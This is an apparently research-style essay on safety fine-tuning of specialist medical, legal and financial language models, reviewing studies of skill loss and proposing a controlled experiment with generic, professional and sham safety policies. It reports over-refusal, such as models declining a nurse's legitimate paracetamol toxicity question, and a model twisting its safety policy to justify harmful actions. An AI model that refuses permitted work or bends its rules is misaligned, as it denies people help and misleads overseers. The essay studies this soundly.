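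The quality of the model that writes the training answers matters, but so does how well it matches the model being trained. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model lost skills on a much wider range of tests. It had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so it may also have had more to lose. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on refusals with reasoning from a DeepSeek model. A smaller DeepSeek model lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, compared with 7.1 for s1.1-32B. The smaller DeepSeek model also gained much less safety.

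On-policy training avoids most of this mismatch because the model writes the answers itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's answers on the new task:

E [ D( π₀(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*) ) ]

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over requests *x* from the new task.

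They first tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network could therefore succeed in many ways, some much closer to its old behaviour than others. How far it moved from that behaviour accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and for 71% in similar experiments with language models.

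Shenfeld and colleagues found that the choice of training labels affected forgetting more than the choice of algorithm. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on arbitrarily chosen correct labels, but supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour caused even less.

Applied to safety, this means some change is unavoidable, since a model has to start refusing requests it used to answer. Copying someone else's phrasing changes the model further without making anyone safer. By the same reasoning, a professional definition might help by reducing how much the model has to change, for example if it lets the model keep answering toxicology questions that a generic rule would make it refuse.

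Distance is probably not the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model kept more of its earlier skill after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though its answers had moved further. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which supervised and on-policy training moved a model almost equally far by another measure, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after supervised training and 95% after on-policy training.

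It may not be enough either for the model to write its own training answers once, before training starts. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on new tasks using correct answers from the starting model, and the models still forgot a great deal. They forgot little or nothing when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This is a reason for caution about the rewriting method, which produces all its answers in advance. However, the tasks were quite different, since Chen and colleagues were teaching skills such as arithmetic reasoning, while most models can already refuse.

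The training settings may also explain much of the forgetting. When Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions with answers from a larger Llama model, it gained 11.1 points on that task and lost 38.5 on average on the others. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) used the same task with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. Supervised fine-tuning then matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss on other tasks.

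In another comparison by Joshi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B trained with gentler settings scored about one point lower on the new task but lost 9.3 fewer points on its earlier skills. They found that on-policy training was less sensitive to the settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting if they chose settings only for performance on the new task.

The main experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate, and neither group looked for one that preserved skill. The adapter training that caused no loss of skill used a rate five times lower. Too high a learning rate may therefore explain part of the damage from short refusals. It could also explain part of the large gap that Wu and colleagues found between training methods under one medical policy.

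This research also suggests a risk in professional data. If clinicians write every refusal, their answers may be further from a model's own style than generic refusals that the model has rewritten. Training on the clinicians' answers could then leave the model with less skill, even if the clinicians define harm better. If the specialist model writes its own refusals under the clinicians' policy, the clinicians can define harm while the model supplies the wording.

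### A safety edit without a professional definition

A medical model can become safer and keep its exam scores without a professional definition of harm or further training. SPECTRA, a method from Chhabra and colleagues, copies a general model's refusal signal into a specialist model through an edit designed to strongly affect harmful requests and have little effect on others. The researchers prepared the edit with general harmful and harmless requests, and used no medical, legal or financial safety data.

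They applied it to specialist versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from its own field.

| Specialist model | Harmful requests answered, before | After | Exam scores, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.78% | 11.56% | PubMedQA 77.5%, MedMCQA 41.7% | 77.5%, 41.7% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.44% | PubMedQA 95.5%, MedMCQA 52.5% | 95.5%, 52.5% |
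| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | Abercrombie 28.4%, Hearsay 65.2% | 29.4%, 63.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.45% | 7.05% | FinanceBench 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.83% | 7.04% | FinanceBench 68.0% | 66.7% |

The medical requests came from MedSafetyBench, so the edit reduced harm by a medical standard that was not used to prepare it. The percentages suggest that the test used all 900 requests in the benchmark's test half. If so, the Llama model answered 259 of them before the edit and 104 afterwards.

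The results for law and finance are mixed. The legal model gained on one legal test and lost on the other. The financial Llama model became hardly any safer, with a change of about two requests out of 142. The FinanceBench differences amount to only two to five questions if the test had its usual 150.

A score of 77.5% is impossible on PubMedQA's usual 500 questions, because it would require 387.5 correct answers, but the scores fit a sample of 200. With that sample, the margin of error would be almost six points for the Llama model, so a small loss can't be ruled out. But there is no sign of the double-digit losses that supervised fine-tuning caused in other experiments.

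Making a specialist model safer while keeping its skill does not require a professional definition of harm. General examples can also work with a method that changes little else about the model, at least judging by two medical exams.

A professional definition may still be useful. Chhabra and colleagues did not compare their edit with one based on medical requests, which might have stopped some of the 104 harmful answers that remained. Some of those answers may have been to requests that only a clinician would recognise as dangerous. The edit also involves no training, so it can't show which definition preserves more skill when developers do train a model.

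Wrongful refusals are the more important gap, because a better definition should reduce them most. SPECTRA raised the medical Llama model's false refusals by only 0.2 points, while five other ways of editing or steering the same model raised them by 8.1 to 98.5 points. But the test used 1,000 general instructions, few of which would sound dangerous. A model could pass it, keep its exam scores and still refuse to tell the nurse how much paracetamol is toxic.

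## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Professional safety data usually differ from generic data in amount, coverage and wording, as well as in how they define harm. To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers would have to change it alone, then repeat the comparison with more and less safety data. None of the studies of specialist models above does this. The test would be cheap to run, but it needs careful controls and more exam questions than most studies use.

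### Three definitions at two doses

Suppose the researchers start with one medical model and 2,000 requests. Some are clearly harmful, some are clearly harmless, and many resemble the paracetamol question, where a toxicologist and a general safety team might disagree. The researchers write a generic policy, a professional policy, and a sham policy that states the generic rules in medical language. One language model then answers every request under each policy, producing three training sets with the same requests but different answers.

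Next, they train two copies of the medical model on each set, one with 500 examples and the other with 2,000, which makes six copies in total. Every copy also trains on the same 20,000 ordinary medical consultations. A seventh copy trains on the consultations alone, to show how the model changes without any safety data.

The seventh copy matters because even training that seems harmless can change a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all of its harmful training sets with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. Most controls barely changed the models' behaviour, but training Ministral-3-14B on secure code moved the average misalignment measure by 0.275. No other control moved it by more than 0.090.

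The professional and generic policies also have to differ on enough requests. If they lead to the same verdict on 1,900 of the 2,000 requests, the experiment compares only 100 answers, or about 25 at the lower dose. The researchers should count the differing verdicts before training and add borderline requests if there are too few.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came close to changing only the specification, though not for a profession. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions. A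 written specification can therefore change what a model learns from identical examples.

The same researchers compared two ways of expanding a list of five rules: explaining the reasons for them or adding detailed subrules. They matched the two expanded documents for length and used the same amount of training data. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The three medical policies should therefore be equally long and explain their rules equally fully. Otherwise, the professional one might do better just because it gives reasons.

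### A sham with medical vocabulary

In the sham, the generic rule "do not help anyone injure themselves or others" might become "in keeping with the duty of non-maleficence, withhold information that could contribute to self-inflicted or third-party injury". A model trained on either version would decline the nurse's question about paracetamol, though one trained on the sham might mention liver toxicity when it declined. The professional policy would let the model answer on a hospital system. If the sham protects as much skill as the professional policy, the medical rules do not explain the protection.

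Clinicians should check the sham before training by applying it and the generic policy to a sample of requests, without knowing which is which. They should reach the same verdicts under both policies.

A similar control changed the conclusion of a study of coding prompts. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a prompt that tells a model to work like a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper and try to refute its own ideas. Given eight attempts at each of 164 problems, a very small model solved 34.8% without the prompt and 56.7% with it. But it also solved 56.7% when the prompt kept the Popperian headings but not the instructions beneath them, and 54.3% with ordinary advice of the same length. The 22-point gain apparently came from having a structured prompt.

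In the same study, an AI judge gave 10 out of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only Popperian labels. A safety judge might similarly give points for clinical language alone, so clinicians should also mark some of the sham model's answers.

Training on the sham policy may itself change a model's behavior. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used almost the same process to generate two sets of training documents, one from Claude's constitution and a control set from a handbook on careful work with no ethical content. Training on the control set made models refuse less and weakened their safety. The medical experiment should therefore compare the sham with the seventh copy as well as with the other two policies.

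If the researchers train with rubrics and reinforcement learning, they also need to train a copy of the model with random scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, so the experiment should include more than one family of models.

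### What the other controls remove

| Held fixed | Rival explanation removed |
|---|---|
| Requests | The professional set covers different subjects |
| Answer writer | One set comes from a better model, or one closer to the specialist's own style |
| Answer length | One set teaches the model to write less |
| Training method and settings | One set gets gentler updates |
| Ordinary medical data | Safety examples take the place of medical training |

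The specialist model is probably the best choice to write the training answers, because a stronger model's answers could teach it medicine. But training on its own answers may not reduce its skills at all, and then the experiment couldn't show whether a better definition protects them. A pilot run with 2,000 generic examples would show whether this happens. If it does, the researchers could use an outside writer for all three sets.

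Refusals are naturally short, which makes it hard to keep answers the same length across policies. The researchers could ask for about 150 words under every policy, and fill out the refusals with reasons and safe alternatives. But explaining refusals may change the effect of dose. *Refuse without Refusal* varied both the wording of refusals and the number of safety examples, from 256 to 2,048. With bare refusals, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 48% to 16% as the number of examples rose. With answers that gave only a reason, the share barely changed, from 71% to 70%. Length explained little of this difference, since cutting each reason to one sentence gave 74% at the lowest dose. An experiment that uses only explained refusals could therefore miss most of the harm that extra safety data do in practice. Repeating the generic cells with bare refusals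 would show how much harm it misses.

Keeping the ordinary data the same matters because a small part of a training mixture can override the rest. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for choosing trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers made 164 of the training decisions favour profit, the figure fell to 13%.

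Even if every copy trains on the same consultations, unsafe answers in them could hide the difference between the policies, so the researchers should first remove answers that plainly contradict any of the three policies. They should also choose the harmless requests carefully, because *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that mixing safety data with general harmless instructions caused strong over-refusal, while mixing it with harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones caused much less.

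### A small test of coverage

In the main experiment, every set could contain half medical requests and half requests about general harms. Two extra copies of the model would each train on 500 medical requests, one under the generic policy and one under the professional policy. If both lose less skill than the copies trained on the mixed sets under the same policies, then limiting the requests to medicine protects skill under either policy.

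All the copies should also take a test of general harms. If the narrow copies refuse more medical questions, the cause could be either the missing general requests or the doubled number of medical ones, since the total stays at 500. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that small sets worked best when they balanced categories of harm and types of safe answer, so a narrow set might also need more examples to reach the same level of safety.

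### Dividing a gain of four points

Suppose the main experiment produces these invented losses on a medical exam, in percentage points:

| Safety data | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Sham | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Professional | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A typical study would compare a large generic set with a small professional one. It would find losses of 6.0 and 2.0 points, respectively, and report that professional standards preserve four points of skill.

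Most of that saving comes from using fewer examples. Cutting the generic set from 2,000 examples to 500 saves 3.5 points without any help from clinicians, and then switching to the professional set saves another 0.5. If the switch comes first, it saves 1.0 point and the cut saves 3.0. The professional definition therefore accounts for 0.5 to 1 point of the four, depending on whether the sets contain 500 or 2,000 examples.

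The sham, which combines medical vocabulary with generic rules, divides this further. At 2,000 examples, the vocabulary saves 0.5 points, leaving 0.5 for the professional rules. At 500 examples, the vocabulary saves 0.3 points and the rules save 0.2.

Suppose a hospital requires 90% safe answers, and only the professional set reaches this with 500 examples, while the generic set needs all 2,000. Using the professional set then saves the hospital the full four points of loss, even though the definition changes the loss by at most one point when the number of examples is the same.

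That verdict depends on the results in the other cells. If 500 sham examples also reached 90%, the hospital could save 3.8 of the four points without any professional rules. If 1,000 generic examples were enough, the generic loss would be about 3.7 points, assuming it rises linearly between the two doses, and the professional set would save only 1.7. It would therefore be useful to add a third dose of 1,000.

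It is also hard to tell whether a model has reached 90%. On the 466 questions of PatientSafetyBench, the margin of error at that level is about ±2.7 points. The AI judge that Shi and colleagues used on this test agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that asking a model each question only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, because a model may refuse a prompt one time and comply the next.

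Retraining adds more variation. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across random seeds, with the same data and settings. A gap of that size could easily change which set appears to meet the hospital's target.

### How many questions and training runs

All the copies take the same exam, so the researchers can compare them question by question. On each question, one copy scores a point more than the other, a point less, or the same. If the copies differ in correctness on a share *d* of *n* questions and have similar accuracy overall, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

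√(*d*/*n*).

If *d* is 10%, the standard error on MedQA's 1,273 questions is 0.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.7 points. MedQA alone could therefore detect the four-point gain in the example, but probably not the part of it that comes from the definition.

Miller gives a formula for planning the size of such a test. To detect a true difference *δ* 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the exam needs about

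*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d*/*δ*²

questions. For a one-point difference, that is 7.84 × 0.10/0.01², or about 7,800. The four medical exams that Han and colleagues used have 7,827 questions between them, so one point is just within reach. Half a point would take about 31,000.

These figures may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared very many model pairs and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. At 60% accuracy, that equals 24% disagreement, and detecting a one-point difference would take nearly 19,000 questions. Two copies of the same specialist should disagree less than a typical pair, but a pilot would have to confirm this.

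Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps, because part of the disagreement is random variation in each model's answers. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Adding exam questions doesn't reduce variation between training runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Even if the medical copies varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a one-point difference between two definitions would take about 16 runs of each, even with unlimited exam questions. If the standard deviation were half a point, it would take about four runs of each.

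Each definition is tested at both doses, so eight runs per cell give 16 runs per definition, or 48 across the six main cells. At ten hours per run, the time PolicyAlign took for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 48 runs would take 480 hours on one processor. But the definition's average effect in the invented example is only 0.75 points, and detecting it would take about 28 runs per definition. Using the same seeds and the same order of consultations in every cell might reduce that number.

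### Which result would support which explanation

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Professional rules protect skill | At each dose, the professional set costs less skill than both the generic set and the sham, with no loss of safety |
| Medical wording protects skill | The sham and the professional set cost about the same, and both cost less than the generic set |
| Less safety data protects skill | All three sets cost about the same at each dose, and more at 2,000 examples than at 500 |
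| Narrow coverage protects skill | The medical-only sets cost less than the broad ones under both policies |
| Professional rules teach safety faster | The sets cost about the same at each dose, but only the professional one reaches the safety target at 500 |

More than one of these can be true, as in the invented example.

The researchers should also record refusals separately from wrong answers, since a better definition ought to reduce refusals most. If the professional set's only advantage were fewer wrong answers, an unnoticed difference in wording or medical content would be a more likely cause than the rules about harm.

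Researchers should define "about the same" in advance, for example as a difference of no more than one point. A claimed benefit should also pass the two tests that İşcan (2026) requires in *Form, Not Content?*, a study of small code models. Training on a model's own errors has to beat no training, and then a placebo that matches errors with the wrong problems. The trained and untrained models each solved eight problems, and the placebo model solved ten, so the study did not confirm a benefit from the errors. In the medical experiment, the professional set would likewise have to beat the generic set and then the sham.

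*A Calibrated Instrument* adds a check on the measurement by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The medical version would compare two groups of generic runs that differ only in their seeds. If these groups appear to differ by a point, a one-point advantage for the professional set means little.

### Questions to ask of a published claim

Few teams will run the whole experiment. A reader can still judge a claim that professional safety data preserve a model's skill by asking five questions:

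1. Are the models equally safe on the same test, preferably one that neither training set was written to match?
2. Did they receive the same dose? If the professional set is smaller, look for a model trained on an equally small generic set.
3. Did the same person or model write both sets of answers?
4. Does the study count refusals separately from wrong answers?
5. Did the researchers train each version several times? As Chandrahas points out, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise from the choice of questions alone, and a single training run per version adds noise that no error bar on the exam score will include.
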